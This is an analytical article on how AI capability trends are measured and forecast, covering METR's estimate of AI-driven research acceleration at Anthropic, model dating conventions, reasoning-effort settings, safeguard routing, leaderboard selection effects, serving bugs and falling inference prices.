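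Readers can examine the AECI trend but must rely on METR's account for much of the rest. That account is more credible because METR kept control of its methods and conclusions and disclosed awkward details, including that one team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period. But METR also acknowledges that it depends on companies for future access.

The size of the ratio matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold at about two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the threshold as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if automation is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic, thinks the company has already crossed this threshold. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its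 research by less than a factor of two. METR calculated from the private version of that report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. With estimates this close to two, an error of 10% or 20% from the dating of models could change whether Anthropic appears to have crossed the policy's threshold.

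### What the unreleased models added

Mowshowitz reports that the estimate was about 1.7 in the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models and rose to about 1.9 once METR included recent internal models. He thinks one could reasonably argue from the public models alone that Anthropic's progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

Anthropic fitted a line to its best models up to Opus 4.6 and found that Mythos Preview was 5.8 AECI points above it, equivalent to about five months of progress at the old rate. Nine days later, Anthropic announced its next public model, Opus 4.7, which was only 1.0 point above the line, within the margin of error. If Anthropic's whole research effort had sped up, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too, unless it was too early for the effect to appear. The results fit a single exceptional model just as well as a general speedup.

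A forecast for next year depends on which explanation is right. Progress continues at about 15 points a year from a higher starting point after a one-time jump, but at nearly 30 points a year after a lasting acceleration. A fit that allows only for a change of slope can't distinguish the two explanations, because it represents any jump as a steeper slope.

Later models can help show whether there was a one-time jump or a lasting change in the rate of progress. If there was only a jump, the models after Mythos Preview should lie on a line parallel to the old trend. The unreleased models lie above that line, which made a lasting change look more likely. Peter Wildeford, an analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes, goes further and argues that the acceleration is visible only when the unreleased models are included.

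The blogger nostalgebraist disagrees that the internal models were needed. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, argues that Anthropic's slope roughly doubled in late 2025 and that the ordinary ECI shows this using only public models. Both readings are possible because the public data include so few record-setting models from the period that a steeper line from late 2025 and a jump in April 2026 pass through nearly the same points.

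The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 is weak evidence on its own, because it is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number and the two come from separate analyses, one by Anthropic and one by METR. The position of the newest unreleased models is stronger evidence, but it depends on the dates METR gave them.

### Which dates did METR use?

Mixing dating conventions in one chart can make steady progress look like acceleration. Suppose that progress is steady and every model has a release lag of three months. A forecaster plots the older models at their release dates and the newest, unreleased ones at the dates when staff got them. The chart then shows what the lab could do three months earlier at the start of a 12-month window, but what it can do that day at the end. The window therefore contains 15 months of progress, and the measured slope is 15 / 12 = 1.25 times the true slope. This is the same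 error as in the table above, where the lag shrinks by three months over a year. In a fitted trend, the exact figure would depend on how many unreleased models there were and where they fell.

METR dated each unreleased model to the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. Brinsa says this puts those models on the same timeline as the ones the public eventually got. That would be true if METR also dated the released models by staff access, which would remove the error. If METR used their public release dates instead, as almost all charts do, part of the error remains. Brinsa gives the rule only for the models that Anthropic never released, so we can't tell from his account whether METR avoided the problem.

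A company's staff can have access to a model weeks before its release. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* charts how much code the company's engineers contribute and marks Mythos Preview twice, once at internal access and once at release.

Two features of METR's data limit the possible error. Most employees get access to a model after its first internal use, so the date of this wider access is closer to a public launch than the full release lag would suggest. LessWrong user dprkay (2026) also noticed in *dprkay's Shortform* that two of the internal models on METR's chart have the same dates as public models, and takes them to be different versions of the same underlying models. Whatever convention METR used to date the models, any mismatch must therefore come from the remaining internal models.

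Even if METR did mix the conventions, the error would be too small to account for the whole result:

| Lag between staff access and release | Spurious factor over 12 months | What remains of 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None, or the same convention throughout | 1.00 | 1.9 |
| 6 weeks | 1.13 | 1.7 |
| 3 months | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 7 months | 1.58 | 1.2 |
| About 11 months | 1.9 | 1.0 |

If progress were steady, Anthropic would need to have been withholding models for almost eleven months to produce a ratio of 1.9, which is longer than any documented case. The six weeks between staff's first use of Mythos Preview and its release to partners is a more realistic delay. With a six-week delay, mixed dates would inflate the ratio by about 13%.

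That is also almost exactly the difference between 1.7 and 1.9. The increase from adding the internal models could therefore come from how the models were dated rather than from extra acceleration. It could equally be real, because public models reflect a recent acceleration late, as the earlier example of a constant lag showed, and adding unreleased models would then correct an underestimate. Dating every model by when staff got access and fitting the trend again would test this directly. Until someone does, a cautious reader could put the AECI ratio at 1.7 to 1.9, before allowing for the much larger uncertainty in the scores.

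### A jump and a steeper slope

A one-time jump and a lasting acceleration may both have happened. Dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways to test this. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fit the data well when the Sonnet models, Anthropic's mid-sized line, were excluded.

This version assumes that Mythos sped up Anthropic's research as soon as staff had it. dprkay considers that unlikely, because training takes time and researchers need time to learn what a better model is useful for. If the steeper line instead starts ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, the ratio becomes 1.69.

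The later slope is steeper than the earlier one whether or not the fit allows for a jump, which agrees with METR's rejection of a jump as the only change. But allowing for a jump reduces the estimate of the lasting acceleration. If the earlier rate was about 15.5 points a year, METR's ratio implies a gain of about 29 points over the next year, and dprkay's implies about 25.

A jump combined with a steeper slope would have a precedent. Epoch AI compared how well eight kinds of curve fit data from 2023 onwards. For three of its four measures, the best fit was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, built from the WeirdML coding benchmark, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests that labs had not aimed their training at that kind of test, in which a model gets only five attempts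 and no outside tools.

The case for a jump at Mythos depends partly on training compute. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's earlier models, so Todd suspected that it was about five times larger and that an unusually big training run had brought future progress forward. Anthropic couldn't keep increasing compute at that rate, so the pace would later fall back. METR, however, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Dprkay finds this hard to reconcile with the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, and wonders whether METR's statement concerns only the change in slope. Another possibility is that Mythos Preview used the expected amount of compute and Opus 4.7 used much less. METR had access to the figures that would settle the question, but they aren't public.

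Delayed release can't explain the jump. A delay moves a model to the right on the chart, which makes it look less advanced for its date. At the old rate of 13.6 points a year, dating Mythos Preview from its first internal use, six weeks earlier, would place it about 1.6 points further above the trend line, though the early version was also weaker. Anthropic also hadn't held back its progress for long, since it had released Opus 4.6 only two months earlier.

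All these fits rest on a handful of recent models with large error bars, and dprkay concedes that the pattern might be noise that happens to match what people expected. Dprkay guesses that Anthropic reached about twice its old pace only recently and was closer to 1.5 times that pace for much of 2026. If so, a single straight line through the whole year would be too steep at the beginning and too shallow at the end.

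### Was Mythos Preview above trend?

Mythos Preview was well above trend on Anthropic's index, but outsiders estimated in spring 2026 that it was roughly on trend on Epoch's. Todd tried to explain the difference by the indices' content. Anthropic's probably contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics at the top of its range.

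A reader of Todd's article pointed out a problem with this explanation. Epoch had not published a score for Mythos Preview, so the chart that placed it on trend used Anthropic's data. The writer Ramez Naam made that chart by converting AECI scores to Epoch's scale, to compare Anthropic's models with those of OpenAI and Google. The two charts therefore compare one set of scores with two different trends, Anthropic's own and the whole industry's, and are not independent measurements of the model.

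The conversion itself is unreliable. Anthropic's index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal, and these overlap only slightly with Epoch's public data. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* warns against comparing scores directly for this reason. Anthropic also published the results only as a plot, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* (abstatisticalconsulting) relies on values read off the image.

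Another discrepancy comes from how the scale is anchored. Epoch sets the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, but Todd heard that Anthropic had given that value to the improved version from later in 2024, which made Anthropic's numbers too high. If Anthropic kept GPT-5 at 150, as Epoch does, the mistake would stretch the scale and exaggerate every score above 150. Correcting it would then bring Mythos Preview even closer to the industry trend. METR's ratio of 1.9 wouldn't change, because stretching the scale multiplies the earlier and later slopes by the same amount.

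Mythos Preview was clearly ahead of the trend in some areas. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined cybersecurity tests into a separate index and found the April version about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Because this comparison is across companies, Anthropic's weak starting position can't explain the result. But cybersecurity was the skill for which Mythos Preview was best known, so the result is weak evidence about its general ability.

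Todd also proposed a test using METR's time horizons. If Mythos Preview really represented six months of progress in two, it should complete tasks of about six hours with 80% success. METR's estimate for the early version was about half that, but the estimate's interval extended past six hours and the finished model was stronger, so the test remains inconclusive.

The choice of comparison group probably explains more of the dispute than any of these details. Anthropic's models had been behind the industry's best on the ECI, so a model could be far above the company's own trend line and still only reach that of other developers. METR's estimate of the acceleration also falls, from 1.9 times to 1.4, when the fit includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks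 than its rivals' models.

nostalgebraist offers a third reason. The industry's trend steepened in 2024 because OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast, while Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's own doubling came in late 2025. On this view each company sped up once, perhaps for the same reason, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and the industry as a whole did not speed up twice. METR's explanation is different. It attributes perhaps 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI's help with research, though it calls this estimate very uncertain and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025.

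The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If Anthropic was catching up on a training method that its rivals already used, its faster pace would add little to the industry's trend once it took the lead. If AI assistance is the main cause, other labs with similar models should speed up too, and the all-developer ratio should rise from 1.4 towards Anthropic's 1.9.

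## How much of a model's ability does the public version show?

Redating the points on a chart moves them left or right but doesn't change their scores, which depend on what the company lets outsiders do with the model. The same trained model can score differently when it has less time to reason, when a filter sends some of its tasks to a weaker model, or when the version on sale differs from the one evaluators tested.

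### Computation per answer

A reasoning model usually does better if it works for longer, and companies let customers control this in several ways. Epoch AI's table of model versions lists OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at four effort levels, from "low" to "xhigh". It lists Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by how much reasoning the model is allowed to write: none, or up to 16,000, 32,000 or 59,000 tokens. OpenAI also sells "Pro" versions of its models, which use more computation on each answer and cost more.

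In this table, GPT-5.5 has an ECI of 158.22 at both low and xhigh effort because the index combines a model's best results from all its settings, and the table repeats the combined score in every row. A customer who runs GPT-5.5 at low effort probably gets weaker performance than 158.22 suggests, but the index doesn't measure how much weaker.

Pro versions have their own names, so Epoch scores them separately:

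| Model | Standard version | Pro version | Difference | Equivalent at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 153.72 | 154.19 | 0.5 points | 12 days |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.13 | 157.73 | 1.6 points | 6 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.22 | 159.35 | 1.1 points | 4 weeks |

The differences are much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, since the interval for GPT-5.5 alone runs from 155.43 to 165.84. They are also differences between the Pro version and the standard version's best results, so they cover only the last step up in spending.

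Even a small score increase can look like progress if the Pro version comes out later. OpenAI's o3-pro is a version of o3 that thinks for longer, and it came out 55 days after o3. In another edition of its table, Epoch AI gives o3 a score of 146.76 and o3-pro a score of 148.75. A gain of about two points in 55 days is close to the index's usual pace, so o3-pro looks like any other new model on the chart. A forecaster who wants to know how quickly training improves models should leave it out.

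To see how much spending matters over its whole range, a forecaster needs a curve of score against cost. METR published one for GPT-5 and several other models. In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, read dollar figures off it. Ord used an hourly cost, which allows a comparison with wages:

hourly cost = cost of a task at the model's time horizon / hours a person needs for that task

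GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for tasks of 45 minutes, or roughly $10 a task, and $120 an hour for tasks of two hours, or $240 a task. Raising the budget per task from $10 to $240, about 25 times as much, therefore lengthened its horizon from 45 minutes to two hours, a factor of 2.7. At METR's current doubling time of 129 days, horizons grow by that factor in six months. If an evaluator tested one model on the small budget and its successor on the large one, the chart would show six months of progress even if the two models were identical.

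The dollar amounts are probably too high, because METR estimated the cost of o3 and GPT-5 from the price of o1, an older and more expensive model. The ratio between the two budgets is more reliable, since a wrong price per token changes both by the same factor.

The budget can change which model performs best. METR made a similar chart for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that measured the budget in tokens instead of dollars, and Ord noticed that o1 did better than o3 or GPT-5 when all three were limited to few tokens. An evaluator with a tight token cap would have found that OpenAI's models got worse between December 2024 and August 2025.

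METR avoids this by letting each model run until its performance stops improving, whatever the cost. But it's hard to know when performance has stopped improving. METR originally published the GPT-5 chart to show that it might have stopped the runs too early. Some models also give no answer until their budget has almost run out, so their curves stay flat and then jump at the end.

### Rate limits and default settings

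A rate limit caps how many requests or tokens a customer can use in a given period. Companies set these limits to share out scarce chips, but the limits also restrict testing. METR's standard evaluation takes about 1,000 runs, which would take 20 days if a company allowed 50 runs a day. An evaluator in a hurry could attempt fewer tasks, which makes the estimate less certain, or choose a lower effort setting, which lowers the score.

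Models without an API are harder still to test, because an evaluator can't easily automate thousands of questions through a website. Epoch's tables mark some entries for GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro as web versions, and list Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro as hosted without an API. The interval for GPT-5.2 Pro is about 12.6 points wide, compared with 10.2 for the standard GPT-5.2. Fewer test results could explain the wider interval, but Epoch doesn't give the reason.

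Default settings have little effect on benchmarks, where the evaluator picks the setting, but a large effect on any series that tracks what customers do. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an example. Anthropic set reasoning effort to high when it introduced Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, its coding tool. Some users found that the model spent so long reasoning that the program seemed frozen. On 4 March 2026, the company lowered the default to medium. In its own tests, medium effort made the model slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks.

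Users soon complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and a selector to make the setting more visible, but most people kept the medium setting. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

Opus 4.6 itself didn't change in those five weeks, and nothing changed for API customers. Benchmarks run through the API would show nothing unusual in March, but a series built from Claude Code sessions, such as tokens per user or the share of tasks that succeed, could show a decline.

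The recovery could mislead a forecaster more than the decline could. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April and by 23 April had made xhigh effort the model's default in Claude Code. Someone who compared typical sessions from March and late April would be comparing Opus 4.6 at medium effort with Opus 4.7 at xhigh, and would attribute the effect of the extra computation to the new model.

From 26 March, a bug also made Claude Code discard the model's earlier reasoning at every turn after a session had been idle for more than an hour, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. The bug also stopped the servers from reusing text they had already processed, and Anthropic thinks this is why some customers reached their usage limits sooner than expected. For about two weeks, the medium default reduced the computation behind a typical answer while the bug made some sessions use up more of their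 allowance, so usage was a poor measure of how much useful work the model was doing.

### Blocked abilities and untrained ones

Anthropic sells the same underlying model as both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, so its scores in those subjects mainly reflect the safeguards.

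The safeguards also lower scores in other subjects. Anthropic published results for the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, in one table. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points out that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, which tests models on tasks in a computer's command line. Anthropic attributed the gap to its cybersecurity safeguards, which had interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking. Anthropic's system card describes the two as configurations of a single model, so training can't account for the difference.

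Since some flagged requests go to a weaker model, Fable's score is an average over two models. If the safeguard diverts a fraction f of the tasks, the main model would have solved a share p of them and the weaker model solves a share q, then

lost score = f × (p − q)

A loss of 5.1 points could mean the safeguard diverted 17% of tasks and the weaker model was 30 percentage points worse at them. It could also mean the safeguard diverted only 5.1% of tasks, all of which Mythos would have solved and the weaker model failed. The published gap is the same in both cases, although they affect a customer differently.

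Fable 5 had already shown how easily users can mistake a safeguard for a weaker model. When it returned in July after the export controls, many users were convinced it had become less intelligent. An outside benchmarking firm found within a day that the parameters hadn't changed. A classifier, a small program that sorts requests, was sending the hardest tasks to Claude Opus 4.8.

Mythos is closer to the capability frontier, and Fable is the version most outsiders can use. The choice between them matters most when a trend line switches from one to the other. A chart that plotted Fable 5.1 and then Mythos 5.2 would count the effect of removing the safeguards as part of the improvement between versions.

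Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and planned to publish its weights (its trained parameters), according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can remove a filter placed around it, so Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training instead of relying on a filter. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

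The released model shows 48 of the 57.5 percentage points that Moonshot could have gained, or about 83%. The loss looks larger when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. Near the top of a test, a few points can represent a considerable difference in ability.

A blocked ability still exists in the model's parameters. The lab's staff can use it immediately, as can approved customers, and an attacker may find a way around the filter. If the company relaxes the safeguard, scores can jump overnight without new training. Adding an ability the model never learned requires further training, which takes data, computation and time.

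Kimi K3.1 Pro falls between these cases. It scored 81%, so it learned a great deal about hacking anyway. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in post-training, where Moonshot used much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. General programming skill probably carries over to hacking. Because the weights are open, others can also train the model on the kind of material Moonshot removed. The 81% is therefore closer to a minimum for what determined users could get from the model.

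The 90.5% figure also suggests that Moonshot had trained a version that got the higher score. That version belongs on the capability frontier, even if nobody outside the company ever used it. Maier cautions that these numbers come from a launch post, and that outsiders couldn't check them before Moonshot published the weights, which it had promised to do by 4 November.

Under both approaches, charts of public models used to forecast cyber risk understate what labs can build. The error may grow as models become more dangerous, because companies have the most reason to suppress the abilities that improve fastest.

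### When the tested version isn't the one on sale

Evaluators sometimes test a different version of a model from the one customers get. The best-known dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena. Visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into ratings. The difference between two models' ratings determines how often one should beat the other, so a model with a 38-point lead should win about 55% of the votes.

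*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests, covering 243 models. It found that some companies tested many private variants and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

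LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the identical copies' ratings had overlapping intervals of roughly 20 points either way, so the difference was ordinary noise. It also rejected a simulated gain of 100 points or more from private testing, because the size of the gain depended on how different the researchers had assumed the variants were. By LMArena's own calculation, a company that tested 50 variants with 3,000 votes would gain about 11 points, and the gain would disappear as new votes came in.

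LMArena is right that the 17-point difference is noise, but a company that publishes only its best result benefits from noise. Suppose a company submits 27 identical copies of a model, each with a random error like the one in Singh and colleagues' experiment. If the reported intervals are 95% intervals, the standard deviation of that error is about 11 points. The highest of the 27 ratings would then be about 22 points too high on average, or two standard deviations. New votes would remove this error, as LMArena argues, so it mainly affects ratings soon after release.

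Choosing between variants that really differ has a lasting effect, and it's a reasonable way to develop a product as long as the company releases the version that won. Meta didn't do this with Llama 4 Maverick. It entered an experimental version in the Arena, customised to appeal to human voters, and offered a different version for download. Willison (2025) reproduces the organisers' statement that Meta should have made this clearer and that they were adding the downloadable version to the leaderboard.

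Llama 4 Maverick scores 132.69 on Epoch's index, slightly below the 134.10 of Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The index measures different skills from the Arena, so the comparison doesn't show how much the customisation helped. It does suggest that a forecaster who relied on the experimental version's rating would have overestimated the model that people could download.

The rules have since become stricter. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, limits listings to models that the public can use or will be able to use within two weeks. A company that previews a model on the site must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released version differs, Arena removes the rating until it can retest the model. Arena treats ratings from private tests as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the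 release, which removes most of the bias from lucky results.

Companies can still test several private variants and choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. Those instructions can affect performance. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt telling the model to keep its answers short. The company later found in tests that the line had lowered scores on one coding evaluation by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and removed it after four days.

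A product name can also cover several versions. Epoch's index gives the March 2023 version of GPT-4 a score of 125.80 and the June version 121.85. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.03 in its March 2025 version, 142.54 in May and 146.18 in June. The intervals overlap, so the declines may be noise, but anyone charting only "GPT-4" or "Gemini 2.5 Pro" would have to pick one of these scores or blend them. Some of Epoch's entries for GPT-5.5 are labeled "pre-release", so part of that model's score may come from a copy that differs slightly from the one OpenAI put on sale.

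### Silent changes to a served model

A company can also change a model's performance without meaning to. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's models noticed inconsistent answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes what the company found:

- A routing error affected requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of them.
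- A wrongly configured server corrupted output from Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from 25 to 28 August, and from Sonnet 4 until 2 September.
- A fault in the software that prepares the model to run on Google's chips affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of chip, so each fault affected different customers at different times. The company denied that it ever lowers quality to cope with demand. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, records that the company had fixed the problems by 17 September.

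The routing error's effect on a benchmark score depends on when the evaluator ran the test. Suppose a model normally solves 60% of a set of tasks and was tested during the worst hour of the error. Even if every affected answer had been wrong, the score would have fallen only to about 50%. In an ordinary hour, the loss would have been much smaller. An index that keeps each model's best result also gives some protection, as long as someone retests the model after the fault is gone.

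Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and more frequent checks of the models it was serving. The Claude Code problems of spring 2026, although they arose in the product, not the servers, suggest that these measures weren't enough. Anthropic's internal tests didn't reproduce the complaints at first. Its staff often used a different build of Claude Code than the public did, and two unrelated experiments hid the bug that deleted the model's reasoning. The company needed more than a week to find the cause.

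It has since promised that more of its staff will use the public build, that it will run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and that it will introduce risky changes gradually. These measures should reduce how long silent changes last. An outside evaluator can guard against those that remain by recording the exact model version and date for each test and repeating a small part of the test later.

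### How much of the acceleration is extra spending?

Reasoning models began to use far more computation per answer at about the time the trend lines steepened. If the extra computation caused the acceleration, the acceleration should end when companies and customers can no longer afford to add more.

The three measures on which progress sped up in Epoch AI's curve-fitting study were the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test. A curve had to predict new results to do well, so fitting the old ones closely wasn't enough. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall, but several other accelerating curves did nearly as well. The study therefore supports an acceleration but doesn't establish its exact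 rate.

The timing is uncertain too. Epoch's separate analysis dates the ECI's acceleration to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. The first reasoning models in its table, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, five months after the ECI's estimated acceleration.

Epoch's study can't separate the effect of using more computation per question from the effect of better training, because companies made both changes within a few months. The fourth measure, the WeirdML V2 index, showed no acceleration, but that result doesn't separate the two effects either. The test limits attempts and tools, but Epoch doesn't describe any limit on how long a model can reason within each attempt, so the test may not restrict the computation that matters most. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a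 modest change of slope. The measures that did accelerate concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically and labs can therefore use reinforcement learning most easily.

Comparing models at the same answer length separates the two more directly. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* does this for a mock US school mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score by 4 percentage points when answers stayed the same length, and letting the trained model write longer answers added another 45. By this measure, 92% of the improvement came from extra computation when the model was used. Ord concedes that using a straight trend line exaggerates this split, because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. However, Ord finds that longer answers still account for most of the gain with any S-shaped curve.

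The 45-point improvement needed both the training and the computation. According to Ord, reinforcement learning teaches a model to make good use of a long chain of reasoning. A model without that training would probably have wasted much of the same budget. Attributing the whole improvement to either the training or the computation is therefore partly a matter of definition.

### Are the costs of AI agents rising too fast?

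In an article on the costs of agents, Ord asks whether this kind of spending can continue. Over seven years, parameter counts in leading models grew about 4,000-fold, and the tokens they generate per task grew about 100,000-fold. If time horizons triple every year and the cost of a task at the horizon also triples, the hourly cost stays the same. If that cost grows faster, agents become more expensive relative to the people they might replace.

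For each model on METR's chart, Ord found the point where the hourly cost was lowest. That lowest cost ranged from about 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Ord also marked the point where a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. At both points, models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, almost three times the engineer's rate, and failed half the time.

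Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. On this view, unsustainable spending drives part of METR's trend, and practical uses will fall further and further behind it. Ord also listed weaknesses in the argument: the chart covered few models, OpenAI's costs were doubtful, and nobody had yet plotted hourly cost against release date.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* replies that costs can rise for two reasons. One is that agents take on longer tasks. An agent normally uses about twice as many tokens on a task twice as long, just as a person would charge for twice as many hours. Its cost stays the same fraction of the human cost, so this kind of progress can continue. The other is that the agent's cost grows as a fraction of the human cost, and only this kind of increase is unsustainable. Redwood suspected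 that most progress in 2025 was of the sustainable kind, but it invented the numbers in its graphs to illustrate the idea.

A later analysis on Redwood Research's blog tested this with METR's data on individual runs. Successful runs on tasks near a model's 50% time horizon typically cost about 3% of what a person would have cost, and this fraction had not risen from one leading model to the next. The analysis also calculated an affordable horizon, the longest task a model has at least a 50% chance of completing within a fixed budget. This horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether the budget was unlimited or 1/32 of the human cost.

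The two sides derive such different costs from METR's data partly because they measure different things. METR's chart shows the maximum a model may spend on any one task, and a run that reaches this limit counts as a failure. Most tasks cost much less than the limit. GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but it needed a limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. The higher limit matters because a few expensive successes on tasks of four hours or more also raise the fitted horizon. Ord's method divides a limit large enough for those long tasks by the length of a much shorter task. According to the analysis on Redwood's blog, this overstates typical hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model.

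Redwood's case also has weaknesses. Models may succeed mainly on cheap tasks, which would make the 3% figure too low. The affordable horizon is less vulnerable to this problem because it counts a task that exceeds the budget as a failure. Including failed runs raises the typical cost for o1-preview, o1 and o3, because their failed runs are also expensive. The cost estimates use average prices for input and output tokens, and fewer models qualify under the strictest budgets.

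The evidence favours Redwood's view that METR's trend does not depend on unaffordable spending. A strict budget lengthens the doubling time only from 3.0 months to 3.3, so paying a larger fraction of the human cost explains at most about a tenth of the measured growth rate.

Ord's result for the mathematics competition can still be right, because most of a model's improvement can come from longer answers even when the model costs a small fraction of a person's wage. This kind of gain is partly a one-time step, since a company can switch from short answers to long ones only once, but at 3% of the human cost there is room for answers to get longer still. Epoch AI adds that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, so an ability that is expensive when a model is released may not stay expensive.

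Some record results depend on unusual spending. Redwood thinks the gold-medal performances at the 2025 mathematical olympiad probably used much more computation relative to human cost than earlier systems had. If a forecaster plots such a result alongside models running on ordinary budgets, the trend line becomes steeper partly because a lab spent more on one demonstration.

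## What do falling prices say about capability?

Record results are expensive at first, but the price of matching them falls quickly. Forecasters track this fall by choosing a benchmark score, such as the one GPT-4 achieved in 2023, and plotting the lowest price over time of any model that matches it. A steep fall can reflect rapid technical progress, but prices also depend on chips, profit margins and which models companies choose to sell.

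In 2025 Epoch AI drew such lines for six benchmarks. It went through models in order of release and added a model to a line if that model reached the chosen score at a lower price per token than any earlier model had. It then fitted an exponential trend to the prices.

One of Epoch's trend lines tracks the price of matching GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens, a weighted average of its input and output prices. A year later Claude 3 Haiku matched its score for 50 cents, and in December 2024 a small model called Phi 4 scored 53% for 12 cents. Epoch's fitted trend falls 40-fold a year. That is steeper than the drop of about 27-fold a year between the first and last prices, because the fitted line starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's.

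Judging by the prices in the same table, the price of matching GPT-4 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by only about 16-fold a year. Across benchmarks and scores, Epoch's estimates ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The fastest declines all began after January 2024. Epoch accepted trend lines fitted to as few as four prices.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Epoch AI left out reasoning models, which write far more tokens per answer. In February 2026, Epoch also acknowledged that the estimate was unusually easy to distort when developers tune their models to benchmarks or accidentally train them on the questions. It suggested a price decline of roughly 5- to 10-fold a year instead.

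### Estimates since 2025

Newer studies count the tokens a model uses and calculate the price of running the whole test. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) did this with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the models that offered the best score for the money, the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. The price of high scores fell much faster than that of low scores. On GPQA Diamond, it fell 31-fold a year in the highest range and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

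The newest estimate is that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year, or 47% a quarter. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) bases this on the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), measures the trend from 2023, and coarser evidence suggests that it goes back to late 2021.

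The price decline also slows with time. Just after a model first reaches a score, the price of that score falls by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini (which Roodman and Bye list as o3) could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold decline.

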